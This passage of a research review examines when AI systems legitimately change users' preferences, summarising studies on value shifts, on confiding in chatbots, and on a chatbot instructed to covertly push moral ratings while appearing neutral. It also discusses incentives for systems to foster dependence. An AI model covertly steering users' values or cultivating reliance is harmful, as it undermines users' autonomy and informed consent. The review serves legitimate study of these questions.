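Two studies from 2026 measured people's preferences before and after they talked to AI systems that had no instructions to change those preferences. In the first, participants briefly gave more weight to personal interests, such as success, relative to social ones. In the second, participants became more inclined to confide in an AI and less inclined to confide in a person. Unlike Bob's scores, these shifts happened to real people, so it matters more whether the conditions can be used to judge if the shifts were legitimate.

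### A thinking partner that recommended nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three dilemmas that people had posted online. Each dilemma set personal interests against social ones. In one, the poster had to choose between a better-paid job elsewhere and staying in the city their partner liked. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote the advice they would give and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

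The experiment introduced AI only at the second dilemma. The researchers randomly assigned 150 participants to discuss it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The model's instructions described it as a thinking partner and barred it from advocating values, recommending an action or settling the dilemma. The other 50 participants read a fixed text, compiled from the same three models' answers, that restated considerations already in the post. The comparison therefore can't detect any effect that reading AI-written text and talking with AI have in common.

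The questionnaire is a revised version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. It consists of 57 short portraits of people with different aims, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Rahman and colleagues split it into three sets of 19 so that nobody saw the same portrait twice. They had first tested the sets on 100 other people and found that each gave nearly the same results as the full version.

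Schwartz sorts values into four groups. Openness to change ($O$) and self-enhancement ($E$), which covers achievement and power, make up personal focus. Conservation ($C$), which covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence ($T$), which covers concern for others, make up social focus. Someone who rates every portrait 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every portrait 3, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating before calculating

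$$\frac{4O + 3E}{7} - \frac{5C + 5T}{10}.$$

Each group's weight is the number of portraits in it. A score of zero means that personal and social values matter equally, and a positive score means that personal values matter more.

All four groups of participants began slightly on the social side. After the second dilemma, those who had talked to a model had moved further towards personal focus than the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of the initial scores gives effect sizes ($d$) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. Experiments designed to change people's values, by naming or challenging those values, have effects of about this size.

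Self-enhancement rose by about 0.55 points relative to the control group, which adds about 0.24 points to the total under the formula. Participants' raw ratings for self-transcendence, or concern for others, changed little, but their average rating across all the portraits rose, so self-transcendence fell relative to that average.

By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 and were no longer statistically significant. About a third of the narrowing came from the control group, which kept drifting towards personal focus. Participants who had talked to a model kept more than half of their overall movement relative to their own starting points. The control group is still the better baseline, because it shows that just repeating the task changes people's responses.

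Rahman and colleagues suggest that the three models pushed in the same direction because commercial models tend to express the priorities of Western, individualistic societies. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Participants who talked to a model also spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma, so the extra thinking may explain part of the shift. Because the researchers didn't score which side the advice took, we don't know whether the shift changed what anyone recommended.

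### Judging a shift that fades

The conversations count as influence in Carroll and colleagues' sense when the fixed text is the baseline. Whether that influence was legitimate depends on the condition.

Whether an influence bound permits these models depends on the cap the designer chooses. A cap of 0.5 points permits all three, a cap of 0.4 rules out ChatGPT, and a cap of 0.3 rules out all three. Nobody has shown which cap is right. The budget proposed by Kanwal and Tran adds up distances over time, so a shift this short adds little to the total. But the shift came just as participants were deciding what to advise, and the budget gives that moment no extra weight. Someone who consults a chatbot before every hard decision might hold their usual values nearly all the time and still make each of those decisions with shifted ones. To set a sensible bound, a designer would need to know how many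 minutes the shift lasts, whether repeated conversations add to it, and whether talking to a friend moves people just as far.

A later change also did not show up in the averages that such a bound compares. At the third dilemma, participants who had talked to a model had become more alike than those in the control group in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though not in which values they favoured.

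Under deference to present preferences, there is nothing to object to if the advice suited the values participants held when they wrote it. Under deference to initial preferences, there may be something to object to, because the same advice might suit their earlier values less well. Researchers could test this by asking participants to judge the same piece of advice before and after a conversation. Applying ParetoUD would also require asking each version of the person whether the conversation was at least as good as none, which the questionnaire does not cover.

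Reflective endorsement is easier to apply here than in Bob's case. Once the shift has faded, participants can judge it by something close to their usual values, so the influence is less likely to have produced their approval. The researchers could have shown people their second piece of advice at the end of the session and asked whether they still agreed with it. They revealed the purpose of the study afterwards and let people withdraw their data, but someone can leave their data in a study without endorsing how it influenced them. Applying Kanwal and Tran's inner coherence constraint would also require information about participants' wants and goals, because a questionnaire about values alone can't detect a conflict between layers.

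Belief preservation gives no clear reason to object, because caring more about success is not a factual error and the study did not measure factual beliefs. The conversations would fail the weak form of the condition if, for example, a model made people think that turning down the job would damage the poster's career more than was likely. To check this, an examiner would have to ask participants what they expected each choice to lead to. It would also help to know whether the models wrote more about careers than about families.

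Participants could steer the conversation and decide for themselves what to advise. But the researchers had told them only that the study concerned giving advice and assessing AI, so they had not consented to a change in their values. Nora Ammann's criterion of self-determination depends on whether they could have slowed or redirected the change, which is difficult for anyone who doesn't know it is happening. The change was not manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, because there is no evidence that anyone intended it. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act would not apply either, since the study found no significant harm.

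### Choosing whom to confide in

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied whom people want to talk to about their emotions. In two experiments, participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month. They rated what they expected from sharing it with an AI and with a human stranger, then chose between the two. About two-thirds chose the AI.

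The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of what participants had chosen. Some participants had a five-minute text conversation with an AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other), and some with another participant. AI and human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic, and everyone knew which kind of partner they had. After exclusions, the analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience.

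On most measures, participants rated the AI above a human only if they had chosen the AI. According to an automated assessment, its replies were no more empathetic in those conversations than in the others. People's approval of the AI therefore depended on both what it did and what they had wanted beforehand.

Afterwards, 70.1% of participants who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that experience with one kind of partner makes people more likely to choose it again. The group sizes also make it possible to work out what participants had chosen at the start.

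| Partner in the conversation | Chose AI beforehand | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking to an AI raised the share who chose AI by about 2 percentage points, while talking to a stranger lowered it by about 17. The comparison is rough because the first question was about the experience people had just recalled and the second was about a future one. It still suggests that most of the gap between the two groups came from people who discovered that they didn't mind talking to a stranger. The AI had a large influence on people's choices compared with a human conversation, but very little net influence compared with their own earlier choices.

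### A month of daily conversations

In a longer study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal subjects, non-personal subjects or whatever they liked. At the beginning and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both.

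Across all 981 people in the analysis, the share selecting a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share selecting a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Both effects are small ($|d|$ = 0.12), but they varied considerably with the subject of the conversations.

| Subject of conversations | Selected a chatbot, day 1 → day 28 | Selected a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
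| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for initial preferences, the researchers estimated that the personal group had about three times the non-personal group's odds of selecting a chatbot at the end, and about 44% lower odds of selecting a human. The open-ended group also selected chatbots more often than the non-personal group, but its smaller decline in selecting humans did not differ significantly from the non-personal group's.

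Attrition makes these results less certain. Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis, and most of the rest had missed daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot had more reason to drop out of the personal group than the non-personal one. Among those who remained, the share who selected a chatbot on day 1 already differed by 11 points between the groups, which would be unusual under random assignment if the groups were of similar size. Adjusting for initial preferences only partly corrects for people leaving because they disliked the conversations. The study also had no group that went without ChatGPT, and it measured what people said they would choose, not whom they confided in.

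### Was it learning about AI?

If people came to prefer AI because they learned what it was like, the weak form of belief preservation would allow the change, but the strict form would not.

The short experiments give some evidence for this explanation. After talking to an AI, participants rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected ($d$ = 0.91), and found it 0.52 points less judgmental ($d$ = 0.50). Those who had wanted a human now rated the AI's support as highly as those who had wanted an AI had expected to rate it. Beliefs about support and judgment had been the strongest predictors of whom people chose before the conversation, so a change in these beliefs would plausibly change the choice. The new beliefs were also based on experience, so someone who expected to feel unsupported and then felt supported has corrected a mistake, at least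 about a five-minute conversation.

However, the largest change in belief was about humans. Participants who talked to a stranger found the stranger 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected ($d$ = 1.02). Those who had chosen a human also received 0.69 points less emotional support than they had hoped for. If fear of judgment was keeping people away from strangers, talking to a stranger corrected that fear, while talking to an AI gave them no chance to correct it. Kanwal and Tran's inequality has no baseline, so this missed chance would not count against the AI, but it would if the inequality used a human conversation as its baseline.

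People also can't learn everything relevant to the choice in five minutes. Participants may have learned how it feels to confide in an AI, but not whether doing so regularly would be good for them or their friendships. Some of their other beliefs may have been wrong from the start. Before the conversation, they thought that sharing their feelings with an AI was more confidential than sharing them with a stranger, but that depends on what the company does with the data. In the month-long study, for example, which participants had consented to, OpenAI gave the researchers access to conversations, and automated classifiers analysed them.

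For the month-long study, Shi and colleagues report no measure of belief, so the question remains open. General familiarity is an unlikely explanation, because the non-personal group used ChatGPT for just as many days and did not come to prefer it for personal issues. The other groups may have learned that ChatGPT was good at discussing personal problems, or they may have formed a habit or become attached to it. People were more likely to select a chatbot at the end if theirs had often validated their feelings (the odds nearly doubled for each standard deviation) or expressed affection. This is consistent with either explanation, since people could have learned that validation was available or come to crave it. People already drawn to AI probably confided in it more, so the causation may also run the other way.

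The decline in selecting humans is harder to explain as learning about AI. Since participants could select both options, discovering that a chatbot was supportive gave them a reason to add it, but no obvious reason to stop selecting people. They may have thought the question asked for their favourite. Otherwise, their feelings or beliefs about confiding in people also changed.

To test the explanation, researchers could give another group accurate descriptions and sample transcripts of a month of personal conversations without having them take part. If that group's preferences shifted as far, information would be enough to explain the change. Researchers could also ask participants to stop the conversations for a month, since a habit should weaken more than knowledge does. The weak form would also require testing whether the new beliefs were accurate. Participants could predict how they would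 feel after confiding in a chatbot and in a friend, and then do both.

### The other conditions and the second study

Deference to initial preferences would count against the random assignment for the 171 participants who had wanted a human and got an AI, but deference to present preferences would allow giving an AI to those who then preferred one. Path dependence could also create an influence incentive. If personal conversations make people more likely to return, rewarding a system for long-term use would also reward it for making conversations personal. The study does not show that anyone trained GPT-4o to do this. To apply ParetoUD, researchers would have to ask people at both the beginning and the end how they would rate a month of such conversations against a month without them.

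Approval at the end of the month would be weak evidence of reflective endorsement, because the conversations may have produced it. Approval after a break would be stronger evidence if people knew how the month had changed their preferences and whether it had affected their friendships. People could also say beforehand whether they would welcome the change, though someone who has never confided in a chatbot may be a poor judge of that.

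Whether the conversations stay within an influence bound can depend on the baseline. Suppose the cap is a change of 10 percentage points in the share selecting a chatbot. The personal group exceeds it whether we compare the group with its own starting point (11.6 points) or with the non-personal group (12.8). The open-ended group stays under the cap compared with its own starting point (9.5) but exceeds it compared with the non-personal group (10.7). A budget would require measurements after day 28 to show how long the shift lasted.

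Whether an influence meets Kanwal and Tran's empowerment constraint depends on what people do. Someone who talks to a chatbot as well as to friends has more options, but someone who loses touch with friends has fewer, and questionnaire answers can't show which happened. Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI could encourage people in emotional conversations to contact other humans as well. That encouragement would also influence the same preference and would have to meet the same conditions.

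Participants in both settings knew they were talking to an AI, so disclosure was not the problem. They had agreed to talk to a chatbot every day, but that doesn't mean they had agreed to want human company less. A service could now use the study's results to get better consent, by telling users roughly how a month of personal conversations changed other people's preferences. Self-determination would also require that users could stop easily if they disliked the change. Many participants did stop, though we don't know whether that was why. Article 5(1)(a) would probably not apply without evidence of something like serious unhealthy dependence.

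### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight actions were, from 1 to 9. One action was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After rating each action, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the action again. Four of the conversations were on neutral topics, such as cats and dogs. In the other four, the chatbot had instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5 without revealing that it was doing so.

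When the chatbot argued for more leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for more strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though that comparison included only 26 people. Average ratings hardly changed for actions that were followed by neutral conversations.

It is less certain that the effect lasted than these figures suggest. Because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, some of the change could be regression to the mean, in which extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at control ratings above and below 5. These did not change significantly straight after the conversation, so the check does not undermine the immediate effect. Two weeks later, the high control ratings had also fallen, while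 the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about where they were. The researchers take this as evidence of lasting persuasion, but the gap between the two had narrowed. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random would avoid the problem, as *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) did by randomly assigning people to one of two models with different moral programming.

The two studies measured different things, so they don't establish that deliberate persuasion lasts and incidental influence fades. Teng's participants rated the same eight actions again and may have remembered their earlier ratings or the arguments. Participants in the thinking-partner study faced a new dilemma and answered questions about general values. A fair comparison would use the same questions and the same delay for both kinds of chatbot.

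The persuasive chatbot's method is easier to condemn than its effect. The chatbot presented itself as neutral while hiding its aim, which violates any condition that requires disclosure or consent to the influence. If its factual claims were accurate, it did not violate the weak form of belief preservation, which doesn't cover moral judgments.

### Influence that people do not notice

Teng's participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers conclude that people were unaware of the influence. In the thinking-partner study, participants rated the model on seven measures, including trust, likeability and the quality of its answers. Together, these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's values moved, which was not statistically significant. People who had only read the fixed text rated the AI about as favourably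 as those who had talked to an AI.

These ratings are a poor guide to whether a chatbot has influenced someone, but they don't measure whether people noticed the influence. A participant could realise that a chatbot was pushing her and still like the chatbot. The thinking-partner study could also have missed a modest relationship between the ratings and the shift, because it had 150 participants and measured individual change imprecisely. A direct test would ask people, before showing them their scores, whether they thought their values had changed and in which direction.

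Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote with the help of a biased AI assistant. Most did not realise that it had influenced their attitudes, and warning them did not reduce the effect. If the same is true of ordinary chatbots, a company could meet a requirement to disclose an influence without making its users any better able to resist it.

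## Where the conditions conflict and why no consensus has emerged

Each condition rules out something that most people would object to. But when a designer applies several conditions to the same system, a change that satisfies one often violates another. Four short constructed examples, with invented numbers, show how this happens.

### Four constructed cases

A man with asthma refuses the steroid inhaler his doctor prescribed because he thinks it contains the steroids bodybuilders take. He asks a health assistant whether this is true. The assistant explains that the inhaler contains a different kind of steroid and shows him the evidence. By that evening, the probability that he will use the inhaler on a given day has risen from 0.1 to 0.9.

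A woman downloads a companion chatbot to have someone to talk to now and then. It never lies to her or misleads her, but as talking to it becomes a habit, the probability that she would rather spend a free evening with it than with other people rises by 0.01 a week, or 0.52 over a year. Nobody asked her beforehand whether she wanted this change, and she would have refused, but a year later she approves of it.

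A ten-year-old boy hates the piano, and his parents sign him up for a tutoring program. The program finds pieces that he enjoys and teaches him what to listen for. Within a year, he is glad of the lessons, and the probability that he chooses music in a free hour has risen from 0.1 to 0.5. It would have stayed at 0.1 without lessons and risen to 0.4 with a good human tutor.

A gambler loses most of his wages on bets and wishes he didn't want to bet. The assistant that manages his money transfers it to his betting account whenever he asks and never comments. He wants to bet exactly as much as he would without the assistant.

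The table applies six tests to these cases. Deference means going by the preferences each person had at the start. The influence bound allows a person's preferences to differ by at most 0.3 from what they would have wanted without the system. Consent has to come from the person whose preferences change, so the parents' consent doesn't count.

| Condition | Health assistant | Companion | Music tutor | Gambler's assistant |
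|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to starting preferences | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Later approval | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes (no change) |
| Influence bound | Fails | Fails from week 31 | Fails | Passes |
| Belief preservation, strict form | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Belief preservation, weak form | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Prior consent | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes (no change) |

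Only the gambler's assistant passes every test, though many people would expect more from an assistant that manages an addicted man's money. The health assistant fails half of them because it tells a man the truth about his medicine. The companion does slightly better than the music tutor because it changes what the woman wants without changing what she believes. Few people would defend the strict form of belief preservation, but if we drop it, the companion and the tutor pass and fail the same tests.

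### Conflicts between pairs of conditions

The health assistant moved the man further in an afternoon (0.8) than the companion moved the woman in a year (0.52), so no single cap on total change could permit the correction and stop the companion within the year. A cap of 0.8 would not restrict the companion until week 81. A speed limit would be even worse, because it would block the health assistant and allow the companion. At a limit of 0.01 a week, the man would need 80 weeks to reach the view that the evidence supports, and until then he would miss his treatment on about half the days.

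Kanwal and Tran's constraints include an influence bound and an epistemic integrity constraint, which concerns accuracy. The two don't formally conflict, because the epistemic integrity constraint permits corrections without requiring them. A health assistant could satisfy both by changing the subject whenever a user mentioned steroids. If the designer required corrections, the assistant could satisfy both only if the user ignored them. A sensible fix is to exempt preference changes that come from more accurate beliefs from the influence bound, but the designer then has to distinguish them from other preference changes.

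Later approval and prior consent conflict in the cases of the companion and the tutor. Requiring the person's own prior consent would rule out the tutor's music lessons, while accepting later approval would allow the companion and any other system that is good at making people glad of what it did to them.

Outside AI, people often resolve this conflict by asking whether the person can consent. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies shape some preferences deliberately, a practice Aristotle defended when he argued that moral education should train desire through habit. They also mention accounts of informed consent in bioethics that depend on a person's capacity to decide. On that approach, parents may consent for a ten-year-old, but nobody else may consent for the woman, who is a capable adult. This distinction seems right, but it relies on the authority of parents, which neither condition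 mentions and which has limits. For example, the same parents might sign their son up for a program that made him love their political party.

Deference also conflicts with growth. If the system has to serve the preferences people start with, the boy never comes to love music. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers a compromise in which the system serves the preferences a person would have if better informed. This works for the man with asthma, who would have wanted the inhaler all along if he had known what was in it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it does not settle cases of genuine value change, where the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

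The boy's case seems to be one of these, because he wasn't wrong about any fact when he hated the piano. If he was wrong about what he would enjoy, and the tutor merely corrected him, then the woman was wrong in the same way about how much she would enjoy her companion. The compromise therefore either applies to neither case or permits both.

### Why all the conditions together favour inaction

A designer who imposes every condition at once to be safe is likely to end up with a system that does nothing. Inaction automatically passes a limit on influence if inaction is the baseline, and it passes tests of consent and belief because it produces no change to examine. Any other policy has to pass each test on its merits. Each added condition can only shrink the set of permitted policies, so a longer list makes it more likely that only inaction remains.

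Carroll and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their eight objectives. They worked out the best policy under each objective in five examples, including those of Bob, Derek and the clickbait reader, and marked the results as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. The results for one objective, privileged reward, depend on which self the designer picks. Of the other seven, only the ban on all influence and ParetoUD had no results marked undesirable. The best policy was inaction in all five examples under the ban and in four under ParetoUD, if we count ordinary news as inaction in the clickbait case. In the fifth, the best policy under ParetoUD was to make the man who drinks too little water anxious about dehydration, which they marked as hard to assess. They stress that the marks are their own normative judgements and that readers may disagree.

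Even inaction might not satisfy Kanwal and Tran's full set of constraints. Their version of reflective endorsement covers everything that happened, including events that didn't change the person's preferences. Once the gambler has lost his savings, he may well wish the assistant had suggested a spending limit, which would have been easy and need not have changed what he wanted. His inner conflict is harder to resolve. As long as he craves betting and wishes he didn't, the disagreement between his layers of preference keeps adding to the total that the inner coherence constraint limits. Ending the conflict means changing either the craving or the wish, and a large enough change would break the influence bound. With strict tolerances, no policy satisfies all the constraints, and Kanwal and Tran do not rank them.

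Inaction isn't neutral either. The gambler's assistant leaves his preferences alone, but it still moves the money. Somebody chose to have it do so immediately and without comment, rather than wait a day or first show him his losses for the month. Kanwal and Tran point out that any design makes some actions easier and others harder.

For people who already use a system, taking it away is also an influence. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. A designer who treats life without Facebook as neutral is therefore choosing a different set of political attitudes as the standard, at least for those users.

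Designers also cannot avoid the problem by leaving preference change out of their models. Carroll and colleagues compare this with trying to make an algorithm fair by hiding people's race or sex from it, which does not stop the algorithm from treating groups differently. Likewise, a system will keep changing what people want even if no one has modelled the change.

### Why the mathematics cannot choose

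Carroll and colleagues argue that a formal model can't settle which influence is legitimate. Their argument relies on Bob and the personal trainer's tired user having identical numbers. Suppose the system should leave Bob alone and nudge the tired user, and that a single model combines the two cases, with chance deciding which one the system meets. An objective that depends only on the model's mathematical structure must treat both people the same way, so it will treat one of them wrongly. No objective of this kind can therefore give the correct answer in every case, even if every case has exactly one.

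A natural objection is that if the difference between conspiracy theories and exercise matters, the designer should include it in the model. Carroll and colleagues accept that their models are incomplete, but they think it would be very hard to get everything relevant out of people, especially as scores. They also think two real situations could produce the same learned scores but call for opposite treatment.

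The reply is partly right. A separate variable for beliefs would distinguish Bob from the trainer's user if the conspiracy content is false. But it would not distinguish the companion from the music tutor, because neither misleads anyone. To separate those two, the designer might add a variable for the options open to each person, since the woman using the companion is drifting away from her friends while the boy with the tutor is gaining a skill. Each new variable separates only some pairs of cases. More importantly, a designer who adds a variable for options, but not one for pleasure or social approval, has already taken a view about what makes influence legitimate.

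The mathematics is still useful for working out what follows from a view. The formal example of Derek showed how a system serving only a person's initial preferences could still have an incentive to change them. That result doesn't depend on any view about poets, but it also doesn't determine whether Derek's ambition or his later misery should count for more.

### Where the authors differ

The models don't settle which self's preferences should count, so authors have to choose, and they choose differently. Kanwal and Tran give a kind of veto to the person's final self. Under ParetoUD, every self the person could become has one. Nora Ammann judges influence by the process of change, and Kazeev and Phan judge it by accuracy and honesty, so their proposals depend less on choosing a self.

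Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that the search for the right self is misguided, because weighing a person's past, present and future selves against one another treats the person as a collection of separate moments. They cite philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, who emphasise the practical unity of a person's life instead. This is a fair criticism of adding up Bob's scores, but it helps less with the woman. Her year with the companion could be either an ordinary part of her life or an interruption of it, and we can't tell which from the unity of her life.

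Researchers also draw the line between belief and preference in different places. Carroll and colleagues combine the two in a single variable, while Kanwal and Tran keep them apart. Carroll and colleagues find it debatable whether someone's preferences have changed when they don't want breakfast because they have just eaten it. Franklin and colleagues distinguish belief from preference in principle, but their broad definition of preference includes people's motivations, among which they list beliefs about consequences.

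The man's belief about his inhaler is a belief about consequences. If that belief is part of his preference, the health assistant changed his preference by 0.8, and an influence bound applies. If it is only a belief, his preference was to stay healthy both before and after the conversation, so there is no change for the bound to limit. People who agree on everything that happened to him can therefore still disagree about whether the bound applies.

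The choice of baseline causes a similar split, because the music program exceeds the cap of 0.3 when compared with no lessons but not when compared with a good human tutor.

Some of these authors say that their proposals don't settle the matter. Kanwal and Tran describe their five constraints as "not uniquely correct". Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive account of how best to treat someone whose preferences change.

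The conclusion that no condition has won general acceptance is based on what these authors have published, not on a survey. A survey might find more agreement, since people have more reason to write a paper when they disagree with the existing ones. The group of authors is also small. Micah Carroll helped write the 2022 study that penalised preference shifts, the 2024 comparison of eight objectives, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, whose other authors include Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton. The three works take different approaches, so part of the variety comes from the same people trying several ideas rather than from rival schools.

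### Acceptable conduct and scaled requirements

Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for acceptable conduct instead of optimal conduct. People have no unified theory of how to help someone whose preferences change, but friends, teachers and doctors usually help in ways that others find acceptable. Similarly, countries hold elections even though theorists have proved that no method of combining many people's preferences can have every property one might want.

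This usefully lowers the standard. A designer no longer has to prove that 0.5 is the right amount of musical enthusiasm for a ten-year-old, only that a year of lessons is within the range of things a decent tutor might do. For the gambler, the range probably includes suggesting a limit but not secretly blocking his account. Not trying to maximise anything about the person also reduces the pressure towards extreme policies.

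But AI systems differ from human helpers in ways that weaken the comparison. People's sense of what is acceptable developed among helpers who get tired, have other friends and can influence only a few people at a time. Hardly anyone would complain if a human friend became slightly more important to the woman each week, but it isn't obvious that the same standard should apply to a product that is always available and does this to millions of people at once. Somebody still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and Carroll and colleagues accept that designers will have to choose between excessive caution and difficult normative judgements.

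Kanwal and Tran suggest matching the requirements to the system's influence. Simpler safeguards may be enough for a system whose effects are small and temporary, while systems that persist, personalise or have large effects need stronger guarantees. This would save effort, since a currency converter, for example, doesn't need a year-long study.

It helps a regulator decide how closely to examine a system, but not what to look for. It also requires an estimate of the influence before anyone has studied it closely. The companion shifts the woman's preferences by about 0.04 in its first month, so a regulator might class it as harmless. A regulator could avoid this mistake by using features that are visible from the start, such as whether the system remembers its users and how often they return. The gambler's assistant is a harder case because it has no influence on his preferences, but its mistakes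 could make him lose his home. The requirements should probably be stricter when the person has more at stake, as well as when the system shifts their preferences further.

### Standards set by social roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences should not be the target at all, because they derive from people's values and reasons and are only evidence of what matters to people. They think an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. An assistant should do what a good assistant would do, which is not always what its user prefers at that moment.

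They think developers already work this way but don't describe it correctly. When raters compare a chatbot's responses, they usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, which are standards for the job, rather than report what they would personally enjoy. Ratings can still reward flattery, but on this view that is an error in measuring the standard, not evidence that the standard should include flattery.

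In their sketch, a good assistant does not assume that it knows what the person wants, or that a preference from one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It lets people's values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, without manipulating or restricting those values. It also considers other people, and may refuse to help its user harm them.

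Roles give plausible answers in the constructed cases, including the pair that the table could not separate.

| System | What the role suggests | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Health assistant | Correcting mistakes about medicine is part of the job | Acceptable, however large the change |
| Music tutor | Developing a pupil's taste is part of the job | Acceptable, if the methods are those of a good tutor |
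| Companion | A good companion doesn't crowd out a person's other relationships | Doubtful |
| Gambler's assistant | A good adviser would mention the losses | Should do more |

Unlike the other conditions, a role can also suggest a baseline (a good human tutor for the tutoring program) and a reason to allow more influence over some preferences than over others. A music tutor may change how a boy feels about Chopin but should not change how he feels about his parents' divorce.

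The proposal is weak because it assumes much of what a condition for legitimate influence was supposed to provide. A good assistant lets values change in "normatively acceptable" ways and doesn't manipulate, but to apply this we need to know which ways are acceptable and what manipulation is. Long practice has supplied rough answers for tutors and doctors. But the role of an AI companion is only a few years old, and the companies that sell companions have the most say in defining it. A company could claim that a good companion is one whose user always wants to come back, a standard the woman's companion fully meets.

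Many systems also have no single role. The same chatbot may help a student with algebra and later listen to her troubles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a general-purpose system should follow the ideal of a good assistant, but they say society will have to decide collectively what that ideal requires.

One proposal is that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards, so that the developers could justify those standards to each of them. If people can't agree, the developers could use the norms people would agree to under suitable conditions. Where a system has little effect on anyone but its user, people could run separate systems with different standards.

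That last option is a poor fit for influence on preferences. The woman's companion affects her far more than it affects anyone else, so the proposal would seem to leave the matter to her and the company. Her friends lose some evenings with her, but they would be unlikely to have a say in the negotiation. Another difficulty is that, over the long run, the people who set the standards will themselves have used companions and assistants for years. If those systems have made people more comfortable with being influenced, the agreed standards will probably reflect that.

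*Positive Alignment* (2026) applies the role-based view to the documents that govern AI models. It argues that these documents should state and justify the standards for each model's role, based on fair deliberation among the people concerned. It also calls for public discussion of which capacities models should cultivate in their users, and of how communities with different ideas of a good life could gain real authorship of the models that serve them. This raises the question of which influence to authorise, as well as which to forbid. A community that decided its tutoring programs should cultivate patience would be authorising influence on its children's preferences, and those who disagreed would want to know what protection they had.

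### Letting each user choose

If no condition suits everybody, perhaps users should choose their own. One person might tell an assistant to correct any factual mistake, however much it changes her plans, but never to encourage her to use it more. Another might welcome being talked into new hobbies but not want to hear about politics.

Franklin and colleagues don't propose such a menu, but their work supports this idea. They think any framework for the ethics of preference change has to include people's preferences about what they want and about how they come to want it. These preferences vary from person to person, and a menu would let a system follow each user's own.

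Letting users choose the conditions would work well for many adults in matters that mostly concern themselves. The man with asthma could accept large changes based on evidence, while the woman could set a low limit on how attached she became, so designers wouldn't need to find one limit for both.

The menu itself would influence people, however, as a consent screen can. If the default lets the companion become as appealing as it can, many users will probably never change the setting. Someone would also have to decide which options to leave off the menu, such as becoming more hostile towards a minority.

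It is also unclear when the user's choice should count. If the woman can change her settings at any time, the companion may have influenced her by the time she relaxes them. If she can't, the settings hold her to what she wanted on the day she installed it. The gambler might ask on Sunday for a strict limit and on Friday night for its removal, which would put his assistant in the same position as Alice's. The boy can't choose for himself, so his parents or his school would have to choose for him, and offering a menu of settings doesn't settle how much they may decide.

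## What a test suite would have to measure

Testing whether an assistant meets the different conditions takes different kinds of evidence, so a test that collects only users' ratings, for example, can check few of them. A test suite can collect the evidence for each condition and report the results separately, without having to settle which condition is right.

### Measurements that follow from the conditions

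To apply an influence bound, testers have to measure preferences before people use the assistant, just afterwards and again some weeks later. A test that stops after the last conversation can't distinguish a passing shift from a lasting one. Rahman and colleagues found a shift that had mostly gone by the next task, but they also cite a 30-minute exercise about values whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later.

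Testers also need to measure preferences at more than one level, because the layers Kanwal and Tran describe can change separately. They can ask people what they prefer, see what they choose when something is at stake, and give them a questionnaire about their values. An assistant might change what someone says about overtime without changing how much overtime they do, or the reverse.

Asking people about their preferences can change them, which is why Kanwal and Tran count measurement as an intervention. A comparison group that answers the same questions deals with most of this problem, since the questions affect both groups. But the first questionnaire could still make people more or less open to the assistant's influence. Testers can check for this by having a random part of each group skip that questionnaire, then comparing the assistant's effect on the final answers between people who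 skipped it and people who took it.

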